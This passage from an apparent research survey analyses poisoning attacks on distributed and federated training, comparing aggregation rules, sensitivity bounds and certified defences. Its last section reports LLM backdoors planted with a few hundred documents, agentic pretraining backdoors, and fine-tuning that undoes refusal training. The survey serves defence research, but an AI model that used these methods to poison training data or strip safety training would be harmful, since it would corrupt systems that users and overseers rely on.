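| 0.5% | 66% / 40% | 62% / 21% | 49% / 26% |
| 1% | 61% / 44% | 64% / 41% | 63% / 39% |
| 5% | 64% / 36% | 56% / 16% | 67% / 42% |
| 10% | 61% / 34% | 63% / 32% | 63% / 39% |
| 20% | 57% / 26% | 50% / 19% | 64% / 35% |
| 50% | 50% / 28% | 46% / 21% | 61% / 28% |

The pruning score has a clear advantage in only one case, when 0.5% of the weights get larger shifts and the workers have similar data. About two-thirds of that 13-point advantage over the middle column comes from Multi-Krum, the rule with the conflicting results. If accuracy under Multi-Krum was 72.4% rather than 15.5%, the advantage shrinks to about 6 points. When the workers had differing data, random positions did more harm at the same 0.5% share, and at shares of 5% or more the pruning score was never the better choice.

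The averages also vary irregularly from row to row. In the middle column with differing data, they are 21%, 41%, 16% and 32%. Nothing about the attack explains this pattern, so differences of about 10 points between neighbouring entries may just reflect variation between runs.

The evidence for biases and normalisation parameters is stronger. Adding them to a random selection made the attack more harmful at all six shares when the data differed, and at four of them when the data were similar. This fits the earlier analysis of reused weights, because each of these parameters in a convolutional network affects a whole channel at every position in the image.

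The pruning score could be a poor guide here. The attackers calculate it at the start of training and use the same positions throughout, although sensitivities change as the network learns. The score also ranks weights by how much removing each one would change the loss, while the attack shifts them by an amount that depends on the noise in their gradients. And the scores favour certain layers, especially the first and last. Choosing weights at random, but taking as many from each layer as the score does, would separate the effect of the layer from that of the individual weight. None of the three columns shows results for such a test.

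The hybrid attack also ignores the sign of each weight's slope, and Özfatura and colleagues leave the choice of direction to future work. The accuracies measured so far may therefore be well above the lowest that the same limits on each weight allow. A bound on the damage must cover the case where every shift has the most harmful sign.

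## How can a defence use a bound on weight sensitivity?

A defender who knows S can work out how many poisoned updates an attacker needs. If each update can put an error of at most ηa into one weight, T updates can put in at most Tηa, which moves the output by at most S × Tηa. To move the output by q, the attacker therefore needs:

```
number of poisoned steps ≥ q / (S × η × a)
```

In the earlier network with two sigmoid layers, S is 0.125. With η = 0.1, a leeway a of 0.01 and a target q of 0.25, the attacker needs at least 2,000 steps. If the aggregation rule allows a leeway 283 times larger (√d for d = 80,000 weights), 8 steps may be enough.

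This budget assumes that the attacker changes only one weight, that S stays valid while the other weights change, and that honest training neither amplifies the error nor spreads it to other weights. The last assumption fails at the first honest step of real training, as it did in the small network. If the loss is convex and η is small enough, the total error across all weights still cannot exceed Tηa, so the budget remains valid if the defender replaces S with L_θ. This limit on the total error is not guaranteed for neural-network losses.

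The budget's usefulness also depends on S. For the ten-layer ReLU network, the worst-case S of 5 × 10¹⁰ gives a minimum far below one step, which is useless to the defender. The first-order value of about 2 gives 125 steps, but this is an estimate.

Where the assumptions hold, the limit on output change is tighter for shorter training runs. In the sigmoid network, 500 steps of fine-tuning could move the output by at most 0.0625. Some defences instead limit the total distance from a trusted set of weights, regardless of the number of steps. *Safety Anchor* (2026) describes a failure of this approach in a language model that had learned to refuse harmful requests. Training on harmful examples made the model comply again while moving its weights an ℓ2 distance of less than 1, whereas learning ordinary tasks moved them by more than 2. Any distance limit loose enough to allow those tasks would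 also have allowed the attack.

### A separate cap for each weight

A defender could give each weight its own limit, so that sensitive weights get less leeway. If no single weight may move the output by more than r in one step, the leeway for weight i is:

```
a_i = r / (η × S_i)
```

For score A in the small network, with r = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the weight w has S = 2, so its gradient component can be off by up to 0.5. The weight from x₁ to h₁ has S = 1, so its gradient component can be off by up to 1. If the attacker can corrupt all d weights at once, dividing every limit by d keeps the total change in the score within r, to first order.

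Enforcing these limits is harder, because the server does not know the honest values. It could clip each component to between −a_i/2 and a_i/2, so that a false value and an honest one never differ by more than a_i. But clipping would also shrink the honest components, from −2 to −0.25 for w and from −1 to −0.5 for the other weight. As a result, w, the weight that most needs to change, would move only an eighth as far as it should.

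These caps tend to cut the largest honest gradients hardest, because a weight's gradient component, like its S, is proportional to the activation it multiplies. The server could spare most honest updates by centring each range on the workers' median instead of on zero, but any error in the median would add to the leeway.

Nobody appears to have published a test of caps set in inverse proportion to S. The closest published method is in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which cleans a model that already has a backdoor. It measures a weight's importance by its Fisher information, an average squared slope of the model's log-probabilities, and lets important weights change only slightly to preserve normal accuracy. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020) uses Fisher information to find the 100 weights that matter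 most to the attacker and to honest participants, but only to measure who has more influence over them. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) describes a defence called FDCR that uses Fisher information to reduce the influence of participants whose updates show an unusual pattern of importance. Caps on whole updates are more common. *FLAME* (2021), for example, caps the length of each update at the median for all participants.

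A test of per-weight caps would need to include attackers who avoid the sensitive weights. The attack in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) can plant a backdoor by changing the weights that matter least to the model's main task, where caps based on normal images would be loosest. A weight can have almost no effect on the output for normal images but a large effect for images with the attacker's trigger. The worst-case S covers both kinds of image, but for deep networks it is usually too large to be useful.

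### Voting over noisy copies of the weights

A different approach makes the final prediction insensitive to small errors in any of the weights. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this for federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send weight changes to a server. In each round, the server combines the changes, scales down all the weights if their ℓ2 norm exceeds a limit, and adds random noise to every weight. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, which vote on each input.

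The vote is stable because two models with nearly equal weights produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies. Suppose the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ in each weight, Xie and colleagues' Theorem 3 implies that the winner stays the same for any other set of weights within this ℓ2 distance:

```
distance = σ × √(−2 × ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²))
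```

With σ = 0.01 and shares of 70% and 10%, the distance is 0.0079. An attacker who can move one weight by 0.001 per step would need at least eight steps to change that vote, if honest training does not amplify the error. The calculation needs no Lipschitz constant and no S, and it holds for any network, even if the faulty weight is a super weight. (The server estimates the shares from a finite number of copies, so with the default settings the guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.)

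This defence requires noise much larger than the distance it certifies. In a network with 80,000 weights, noise of 0.01 per weight has a total length of about 2.8, roughly 350 times that distance. The network must still classify correctly with this noise in its weights, or no class will win clearly enough to be certified.

To certify predictions against poisoned data, Xie and colleagues also needed a limit on how far the data can move the weights. Their proof of this limit assumes that the loss is smooth and convex and that all attackers act in the same round. They then derive a certified radius, the largest change to each poisoned example that cannot alter the prediction. In their MNIST set-up, one of 20 participants poisons 5% of each batch and multiplies its update by 10. For a vote of 70% to 10%, the formula gives a radius of about 1.3, well above the change of 0.1 that the attacker made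 to each image. If the attacker multiplied its update by 100, the radius would fall to 0.13.

These figures leave out the attackers' changes to the labels of the poisoned images, because Xie and colleagues calculated the constant for their model by assuming that each altered example keeps its label.

The experiments covered only logistic regression, a single-layer model with a convex loss, trained on handwritten digits, handwritten letters and loan records. More noise during training gave larger radii but lower accuracy. The noise added for the final vote reduced accuracy only slightly. Replacing the average with an aggregation rule that gives outliers less weight allowed much larger radii.

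In theory, honest rounds after the attack should also enlarge the radius, but in the tests they did not. The cause is the formula, rather than the numerical problems in computer arithmetic that Xie and colleagues blame. Each later round contributes a factor that depends on the clipping limit divided by the noise. In these tests that ratio was at least 200, so the factor differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, and no realistic amount of honest training would make a difference to the radius. The actual distance between the clean and poisoned models did shrink after the attack, so the certificate does not reflect the model's recovery.

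In the later tests in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, adding enough noise to stop the paper's backdoor in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy on its main task by nearly half, compared with plain averaging.

### Clipping and noise in the gradients

The defender can also act before a false gradient reaches the weights. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed that poisoned examples tend to produce longer gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients point in different directions. They borrowed a training method from privacy research that limits how much any single example can change the model by clipping each example's gradient and then adding noise.

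In the main tests, an attacker who knows the model adds correctly labelled but carefully altered examples to the data for further training, so that the model will misclassify one chosen input. The last column gives the share of the model's original accuracy that was lost because of the defence.

| Attack | Defence | Success without defence | Success with defence | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
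| One false example, shopping records | Clipping at 0.1 | 47% | 9% | under 10% |
| One false example, CIFAR-10 | Clipping at 0.1 | 50% | 21% | 48% |
| One false example, CIFAR-10 | Clipping and noise | 50% | 21% | 15% |
| Several false examples, shopping records | Clipping at 0.1 | 100% | over 94% | about 1% |
| Several false examples, shopping records | Clipping at 4 and noise | 100% | 7% | 75% |

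When the attacker could use several false examples, clipping alone hardly lowered the attack's success rate, but it raised the number of examples needed. As Hong and colleagues tightened the clipping limit from 8 to 0.1, that number rose from 1.1 to 5.4 on average. The simple budget formula would predict a much larger rise, since the limit fell by a factor of 80. Clipping probably achieved less because it also shortened the gradients from clean examples, which move the model back towards the right answer. Limits below 0.1 brought no further benefit.

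Clipping had mixed results against attacks on overall accuracy. When the training data included false examples with randomly flipped labels, numbering 40% of the clean examples, a linear classifier lost 2.8% of its accuracy without clipping and 1.1% with it. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack, and one clipping limit increased the accuracy loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. Hong and colleagues call that attack unrealistic because its 4,320 false examples were copies of three images, which a defender could easily spot.

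Using the defence only before the attack also helped. When the original training included clipping and noise, a single false example succeeded in 17% of cases during ordinary further training, compared with 47% for a normally trained model. An attacker with several examples still always succeeded, but needed an average of 3.5 instead of 1.8.

An attacker who knows the noise level can adapt to it. *Witches' Brew* (2020) reports that designing the false examples with the same clipping and noise works well as a counter-attack. Tight clipping can also reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. *SparseFed* (2021) reports that clipping participants' updates at a norm of 5 did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but clipping at 3 reduced it by more than 5%.

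The attackers Hong and colleagues studied could not alter a gradient directly, so the results do not cover the 2018 single-component attack, which clipping limits only loosely.

### Checking what passes between layers

Models too large for one machine need a different defence, because each machine may hold only a few layers. It passes activations to the next machine and receives gradients back. A malicious machine can corrupt either, and there may be no complete gradients to compare. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted checkers between the stages. Each checker keeps running averages of the activations and gradients, and flags a machine whose values differ from the average by more than a threshold τ. The checker measures this difference in four ways, including the average absolute difference and the share of values with the wrong sign.

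Their analysis links this threshold to the effect on training, using Lipschitz constants for each stage:

1. If a measure of difference has Lipschitz constant L_Ω and a share γ of a stage's machines are malicious, an undetected activation error ε is at most τ / (L_Ω(1 + γ)).
2. The resulting error in that stage's weight gradients is at most γ × G × ε. Here G is the stage's Lipschitz constant for its weights, multiplied by the constants of all the later stages for their inputs.
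3. If gradient errors stay within a limit ζ, training approaches a region where the average squared gradient is small, apart from a term that grows with ζ² and another from ordinary noise.

This is the kind of chain sought in the 2018 question, but its first two links do not hold as stated. The argument for the first shows only that errors below the limit go unnoticed, not that all larger errors get caught. For example, multiplying all the activations by 100 changes no signs, so the sign measure alone would miss it. The average absolute difference allows a valid limit, but a loose one for a single value. An error of 10 in one of 1,024 activations raises the average difference by only about 0.01.

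A small example shows the problem with the second link. Suppose a stage multiplies its input x by a weight θ, the rest of the network multiplies the result by 10, and the loss is half the squared error. When there is only one machine per stage, and that machine is malicious, the lemma limits the gradient error to 10xε. The true error is 100xε, because the wrong activation also changes the slope of the loss at the output, and that change passes back through the factor of 10. Even a corrected G could be enormous in a deep model, for the same reason that the worst-case S could be.

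The third link, like the convergence proof for Krum, does not rule out a poor final model, so the evidence for the method comes mostly from tests. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 machines. A quarter of the machines at each stage were malicious. A lower loss is better.

| Attack | Malicious machines caught | Final loss without checks | Final loss with checks |
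|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Subtle noise in activations | 100% | 7.68 | 3.83 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 79% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

The checkers caught the attacks that would have ruined training. The attacks they missed did far less damage, as the theory predicts, but the damage was not negligible, since a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means a perplexity about 19% higher. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the checkers caught 69% of the malicious machines, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

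The tests assumed that the first and last stages were honest and that nobody attacked during the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps. The attacks changed whole lists of values or a random share of them, never a single chosen value. SENTINEL also relies on a separate rule, such as Krum or Bulyan, to combine weight gradients, so it does not replace the defences against the 2018 attack.

### Training networks to tolerate wrong weights

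If training could make S smaller, every poisoned step would do less harm. Training would have to lower S throughout the network, because rescaling the weights can easily move sensitivity from one layer to another. For example, doubling the small network's first-layer weights and halving its output weights leaves every score unchanged, but S for w falls from 2 to 1 and S for the weight from h₁ to A rises from 1.5 to 3.

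*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) compares two training methods intended for analogue chips, which store weights imprecisely. One adds fresh random noise to the weights for every batch and calculates the gradient from the noisy weights. The other, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights, which steers training towards regions where the loss is flat.

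They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, then added noise to the trained weights. They set the noise relative to the largest weight in the same filter, so a network cannot gain an advantage by scaling up its weights.

| Training method | No noise | 2% noise | 5% noise | 7% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 77.2% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| With 5% weight noise | 78.7% | 77.7% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
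| With 8% weight noise | 77.1% | 76.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 81.2% | 78.7% | 64.4% | 53.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 72.3% | 71.0% | 50.9% | 19.0% |

Training with 8% noise lowered accuracy by about two points on an undisturbed network and raised it by 14 points at the highest noise level. Mild SAM improved accuracy in every column, although it calculates two gradients for each update. Strong SAM did worse than ordinary training throughout. Jacobson and colleagues found that it led training into flat regions early on, where the gradients were too small for further progress. Starting with no disturbance and increasing it gradually helped both methods, and raised the best accuracy at 7% noise to 65.3%.

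Training with more noise than the network would meet in use usually helped. Jacobson and colleagues support this with a theorem that bounds the loss on new data by the sum of two terms. The first is the loss during training, which rises with stronger training noise. The second depends on the size of the weights relative to the noise, and it falls as the noise gets stronger.

The tests used random noise and simulated chip errors, not poisoning. Random noise reaches every weight, so training with it should discourage a network from depending heavily on any single weight, as some language models do on a super weight. Training with noise does not protect against sensitivity that appears only on images with a trigger, because the honest training data contains no such images. A network that tolerates random errors may also fail when an attacker chooses the sign of each error.

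Related methods do target malicious training data, in language models that customers can fine-tune on their own examples. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) simulates an attack while the model is still learning to behave safely. It takes a small step along the gradient of some harmful examples, calculates their gradient again at the new point, and adds the difference between the two gradients to the ordinary safety gradient. This steers the model towards weights from which a harmful step makes little progress. *Antibody* (2026) adds a term for flatness so that harmful examples produce small gradients, then gives those examples less influence during fine-tuning. Both methods try to limit how far harmful data can move the weights, which would reduce a in the budget formula but may leave S as large as before.

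## Do these bounds show what no defence can achieve?

The sensitivity bounds alone cannot show this. They limit the damage that a given weight error can do under any attack. An impossibility result must show that some attack does harm whatever the defender does. Even a tight bound describes only the worst case for a network, and does not establish whether poisoning can cause it.

An attack that beats one defence does not show that every defence will fail. The 2018 paper whose attack defeated Krum and the medoid also proposed Bulyan as a defence against it. A proof of a limit on every defence must assume that training has to work when nobody attacks. Otherwise, a server that ignores its workers and never changes a weight would be a counterexample, because it is immune to poisoning.

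The sensitivity results show that an attacker needs an error of at least the margin divided by S to flip a prediction through one weight. This limits what defences can achieve only if poisoning can cause an error that large in the weight whatever the defender does.

### Two situations that look the same

In one simple case, it can. Suppose 39 workers train only the weight w in the small network, and each worker's loss is half the squared difference between w and the value its data favour. Thirty workers send gradients that favour 0.5, and nine send gradients that favour 1.5. Up to nine workers may be Byzantine, and the server is given this limit.

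If the nine are attackers, the right value is 0.5. But the nine may be honest workers with unusual data, while nine of the other thirty are attackers. The honest average is then (21 × 0.5 + 9 × 1.5)/30 = 0.8. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it ends with the same w, which must be wrong by at least 0.15 in one of them. Choosing w at random does not help on average.

For the input (1, 2), an error of 0.15 in w changes score A by 0.3 and the margin by 0.15. This links the attack to its effect on the output, and it holds for any aggregation rule and any number of rounds. The step from the weight error to the output uses the output's exact slope, because an upper bound such as S does not guarantee that the output changes at all.

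The attackers in this example need only false data, since they behave exactly as honest workers with different data would. Larger batches reduce noise but not real differences between workers. Worker histories don't help either, because an honest worker with unusual data also stands out in every round. To tell them apart, the server would need outside information, such as trusted examples.

When attackers can make up half the workers, the error they can cause has no limit. If ten workers send 0.5, ten send 1,000, and either group may be Byzantine, any answer is wrong by about 500 or more in one of the two cases. Attackers can make that error as large as they like by replacing 1,000 with a larger number. The share of bad inputs at which the possible error becomes unlimited is called the breakdown point. The coordinate-wise median keeps the error limited for any share below one half, so one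 half is the highest breakdown point a rule can achieve without outside information.

Below one half, the same reasoning limits how good a rule's guarantee can be. Suppose a rule promises that its error in one component is at most some multiple of the honest workers' standard deviation, s. In the first situation the honest workers agree perfectly, so the rule must return exactly 0.5. In the second situation that answer is wrong by 0.3, while s is 0.458. The multiple must therefore be at least 0.65. In general, it must be at least:

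```
√( f / (n − 2f) )
```

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) cites this limit from earlier work. For 39 workers with 9 attackers, the trimmed mean has a proved limit of 1.9s, so its guarantee for a single component is within a factor of three of the best possible.

If the two groups disagree by the same amount in every component, each component has the unavoidable error of 0.15. The length of the full error vector is then 0.15 × √d, or about 42 for 80,000 weights. Bouaziz and colleagues cite a theorem from *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, by El-Mhamdi and others, in which the minimum error also grows with the differences in the data and the size of the model.

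### When computation weakens a guarantee

Some aggregation rules guarantee that the error is at most a fixed multiple of the honest gradients' standard deviation in the direction where it is largest, and that multiple does not depend on d. In the example above, though, that standard deviation grows with √d. One such rule, filtering, works because false gradients can move the average far only by pushing in a common direction, which raises the variance in that direction. The server finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. If the variance there exceeds a threshold, the server removes gradients that lie far out along that direction, then repeats.

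Finding the direction from the full covariance table takes about d³ operations. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) estimates that this takes 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 components. The paper's digit classifier had 320,000. Practical versions of the defence therefore cut each gradient into pieces of 1,000 components and filter each piece separately.

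Their attack, HiDRA, exploits the cutting of the gradient into pieces. In each piece, the malicious workers place all their false gradients at the same point, just close enough to the honest average to keep the variance below the threshold. If a fifth of the workers are malicious and the threshold is about 4.5 times the honest variance, the attack can move the average of each piece by about 0.9 honest standard deviations. Over 320 pieces, the total error is √320, or about 18, times as large as in one piece, so the error again grows with √d.

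With 20 malicious participants among 100, accuracy on MNIST fell from 94% to 7%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 62 percentage points. Earlier attacks had lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Attackers who could see only their own gradients still lowered it by 86 points on MNIST and 26 on CIFAR-10.

Choudhary and colleagues call the computational obstacle fundamental for deterministic rules that must work on all kinds of gradients. They prove that, for one family of inputs, a fast rule with a guarantee independent of d could also be used to find the direction of greatest variance quickly. But that problem is easy when there are few workers, because the gradients of n workers vary in fewer than n directions and the server can find the largest variance from an n × n table of their inner products. With 100 workers and 320,000 weights, filling the table takes about 3 billion multiplications,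 which a modern computer can do in seconds.

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) offers another way round the obstacle. Its rule, RandEigen, uses random projections to compress each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers, roughly preserving the distances between gradients. It filters whole gradients and stops when the largest variance stops changing, so an attacker has no fixed threshold to stay just below. Under the HiDRA attack, a digit classifier trained with RandEigen reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 9.8% for filtering in pieces. Each aggregation took about 2 seconds instead of 37.

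The proof for RandEigen is much weaker than these results. It holds only if fewer than one worker in twelve is Byzantine, and it bounds only the average error over the rule's random choices. The bound is √20 × (2n/f + 2) honest standard deviations, which oddly rises as attackers become rarer. It is about 116 when one worker in twelve is Byzantine and 903 when one in a hundred is, compared with a √d of 512 for the classifier in the tests. Even so, the tests suggest that HiDRA exposed a weakness of filtering in pieces rather than a limit on every defence.

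### Hoang's threshold for the number of parameters

Large models may also be vulnerable because each honest example tells training very little about the right direction. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies linear and logistic regression with d parameters, trained on H honest and P poisoned examples. The server calculates a gradient for each example and combines them using either the geometric median or a clipped mean. According to Theorem 1, poisoners can pick any model and make the combined gradient zero there if:

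```
d ≥ 169 × H² / P²
```

The proof for the geometric median treats each gradient as pulling the median towards itself with one unit of force, however far away it is. The median stays at zero if the combined pull of the honest gradients is no larger than the number of gradients that are exactly zero, and the poisoners supply P of these. In linear regression, they can do this with random inputs labelled with their target model's predictions, so the inputs look just like honest ones.

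Honest examples pull the model only weakly because each example's gradient points along its own input. In many dimensions, a random input is almost at right angles to any given direction, including the one in which the model should move. The honest pulls therefore largely cancel, leaving at most about 13/√d per example. Their total is at most about 13H/√d, which is no larger than P when the formula holds.

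With one poisoned example for every hundred honest ones, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. But the theorem also requires H, the number of honest examples, to be at least 6,272 × d × ln d, where d is the number of parameters. For a model of that size, this is about 150 billion honest examples. The smallest model the theorem covers has 1,024 parameters and needs about 45 million honest examples and 18 million poisoned ones. The theorem also assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in every direction, which is not true of photographs. Training would stay at the target if it got there, but the theorem does not show that it would get there.

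Hoang's experiments used the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which the theorem does not cover. The attackers sent false gradients instead of false examples, and in the tests on artificial data they knew the true model. Two attackers among 5,000 honest examples were enough to seriously damage linear regression with a trimmed mean. By the formula, two attackers should need a model with about a billion parameters to do this, but the models had at most 5,000.

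In other tests, models classified digits and pictures of clothing, with up to about 1% of the gradients poisoned. As the number of parameters grew, the error under attack first fell and then rose. In the tests on artificial data, the best model size shrank as the number of poisoned examples increased. Larger models can therefore do worse under attack even well below the threshold and with rules that the theorem doesn't cover.

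For neural networks, Hoang offers only an informal argument for multiplying the threshold by roughly the number of classes, and expects the real threshold to be higher still. Hoang relies on this argument to suggest that models in highly adversarial settings should not exceed billions of parameters.

### Which weights can false data reach?

The theorems on minimal weight changes identify the nearest harmful weights, but an attacker who poisons the data also has to make training settle there. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call a set of weights reachable if adding some set of poisoned examples to the clean data makes the total gradient zero at those weights. In linear regression, if poisoned examples can be arbitrarily extreme, any positive share of them is enough to reach any target weights.

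Logistic regression is different. An example that supports the target model pulls less and less once that model classifies it confidently, so making the example more extreme eventually stops helping. Multiplying each weight by its gradient component and adding up the products gives a number that no example can push below −0.278. Poisoned examples must cancel the clean data's value of this number, so the attacker needs at least:

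```
poisoned examples per clean example
    = (sum of weight × average clean gradient component) / 0.278
```

If the sum is negative, any positive share of poisoned data is enough. Suppose a model has one weight, and every clean input, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, equals 1. Training on the clean data pushes the weight upwards. For every 100 clean examples, the attacker needs about 19 poisoned ones to make the weight settle at −0.1, and about 630 to make it settle at −2.

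This calculation reveals a gap in Hoang's proof. Hoang's Lemma 1 states that a single example can produce any gradient in both linear and logistic regression, but the limit of −0.278 rules this out for logistic regression. The result for the geometric median still holds, because it requires only zero gradients, which an input of all zeros produces. The result for logistic regression with a clipped mean needs another proof for some target models.

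For neural networks, Lu and colleagues derived a similar minimum from the final layer. An attacker with fewer poisoned examples than this cannot reach the target weights, though having more does not guarantee success. To get harmful target weights, Lu and colleagues first overwrote the network's weights directly, then searched for poisoned images that would make training produce those weights. The thresholds they report are about four to eleven times higher than the minimums below and predicted the results better, but they are not proved for more than two classes.

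| Model and data | Accuracy lost by overwriting weights | Proved minimum of poisoned data, relative to clean data | Lost with 3% poisoned data | Lost with 10% | Lost with 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 points | about 29% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | about 25% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | about 33% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
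| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.8 | about 10% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

Poisoning can do serious damage even when it cannot reach the target weights. With 3% poisoned data, ResNet-18 did not reach them, but it still lost almost two-thirds as much accuracy as it would have lost there. To prove that poisoning cannot do a certain amount of damage, a defender would have to rule out every set of weights that does that much damage. Lu and colleagues reduced the harm somewhat by keeping pixel values within the range of the clean images, which cut the convolutional network's accuracy loss with 3% poisoned data from 9.6 points to 5.9.

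A target that differs from the honest model in only one weight, w, is especially hard to reach. Moving w changes the gradient components of other weights, which is how an error in w spread through the small network. The poisoned data must cancel all these changes at once, or the other weights will move too.

### False data cannot imitate every false gradient

False data can produce only some of the gradients that a Byzantine worker can send. A proof that no defence can stop false data therefore applies to Byzantine workers too, but a proof that no defence can stop Byzantine workers may not apply to false data.

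The 2018 attack is a clear example of the difference. In a ReLU network, no amount of false data can make the average gradient wrong in just one component, unless the corresponding weight is zero. To see why, multiply all the weights into a hidden unit by 1.01 and divide all the weights out of it by 1.01. The network's outputs stay the same for every input, so the loss on every possible example stays the same too. The gradient must therefore satisfy:

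```
sum over incoming weights of (weight × gradient component)
  = sum over outgoing weights of (weight × gradient component)
```

For h₁ in the earlier training step, both sides are −1.5. When the attacker changes the component for w from −2 to 3, the left side becomes 1 and the right side stays at −1.5. No set of training examples can produce that gradient. But false data may still shift one weight much more than the others, because Adam and the coordinate-wise aggregation rules treat each component separately and can make the two sides unequal.

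False data can also do harm without such precision, but much less when training uses Adam. In tests by Bouaziz and colleagues with Adam and plain averaging, replacing 1% of the gradients with false ones reduced a classifier to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. When they instead used images designed to produce similar gradients, the best accuracy was about 66%, compared with 67% without an attack. When 20% of the images were poisoned, the best accuracy fell only to 61–63%, but the network took 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach it instead of 4.

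Boudou and colleagues proved that the two kinds of attack differ in their effect on how well a model performs on new data. They measured how much the loss can change when one honest training example changes, which limits the difference between training loss and loss on new data. Their main results are for convex losses and, with f bad workers among n, a rule that averages the set of n − f gradients with the smallest maximum variance in any direction. Workers with false data add a term proportional to f/(n − f) to the change in loss. Byzantine workers, if they make up at least a third of the total, can add at least a constant times √(f/(n − 2f)). With 7 bad workers among 15, f/(n − f) is 0.88 and √(f/(n − 2f)) is 2.65.

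Byzantine workers can do more harm than poisoners because they see the honest gradients and can change their behaviour when a single honest example changes, while poisoners must choose their data before training starts. In small tests, Byzantine workers also did more harm when they made up less than a third of all workers, but nobody has proved that the gap in that range is more than a constant factor. They have no such advantage in limiting how well training can fit the honest workers' data, because the best rules already guarantee an error against Byzantine workers as small as any rule can guarantee against false data.

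### A constant number of documents

Most of these limits depend on the attacker's share of the workers or data, but that share can be a poor guide to the danger from a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments by Souly and colleagues (2025) on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers added 250 documents to the training data, 0.00016% of the data in the largest training run, and planted a backdoor that only made the models produce gibberish. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant as models and their datasets grew, and 100 were generally too few.

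The limits in this section would not have predicted this result. With such a small share of attackers, the unavoidable error in one component is only about 0.1% of the honest spread. Hoang's formula, if it applied to language models, would require about 66 trillion parameters. The two are consistent because an impossibility result gives the harm that no defence can prevent, and the harm in an undefended system can be far greater. A backdoor can also leave the average loss almost unchanged, since it affects only inputs that contain the trigger.

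A defender therefore cannot dismiss an attack just because it poisons a tiny share of the data. A guarantee against a fixed share of poisoned data covers more poisoned documents as the dataset grows, but it helps only if that share is larger than the attacker's and the method works at that scale. Abstract Gradient Training certifies against a stated number of poisoned examples per batch, but the published certificates are for models far smaller than these.

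*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) concludes that, in general, the number of poisoned samples matters, not their share of the training data. Later evidence suggests that this may not hold for more complicated behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor worked on 20% of prompts, given 32 attempts at each, when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the last stage of training. Even 0.0005% is three times the share that Souly and colleagues used in their largest run. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the number of documents an attacker needs probably depends on what the backdoor has to do.
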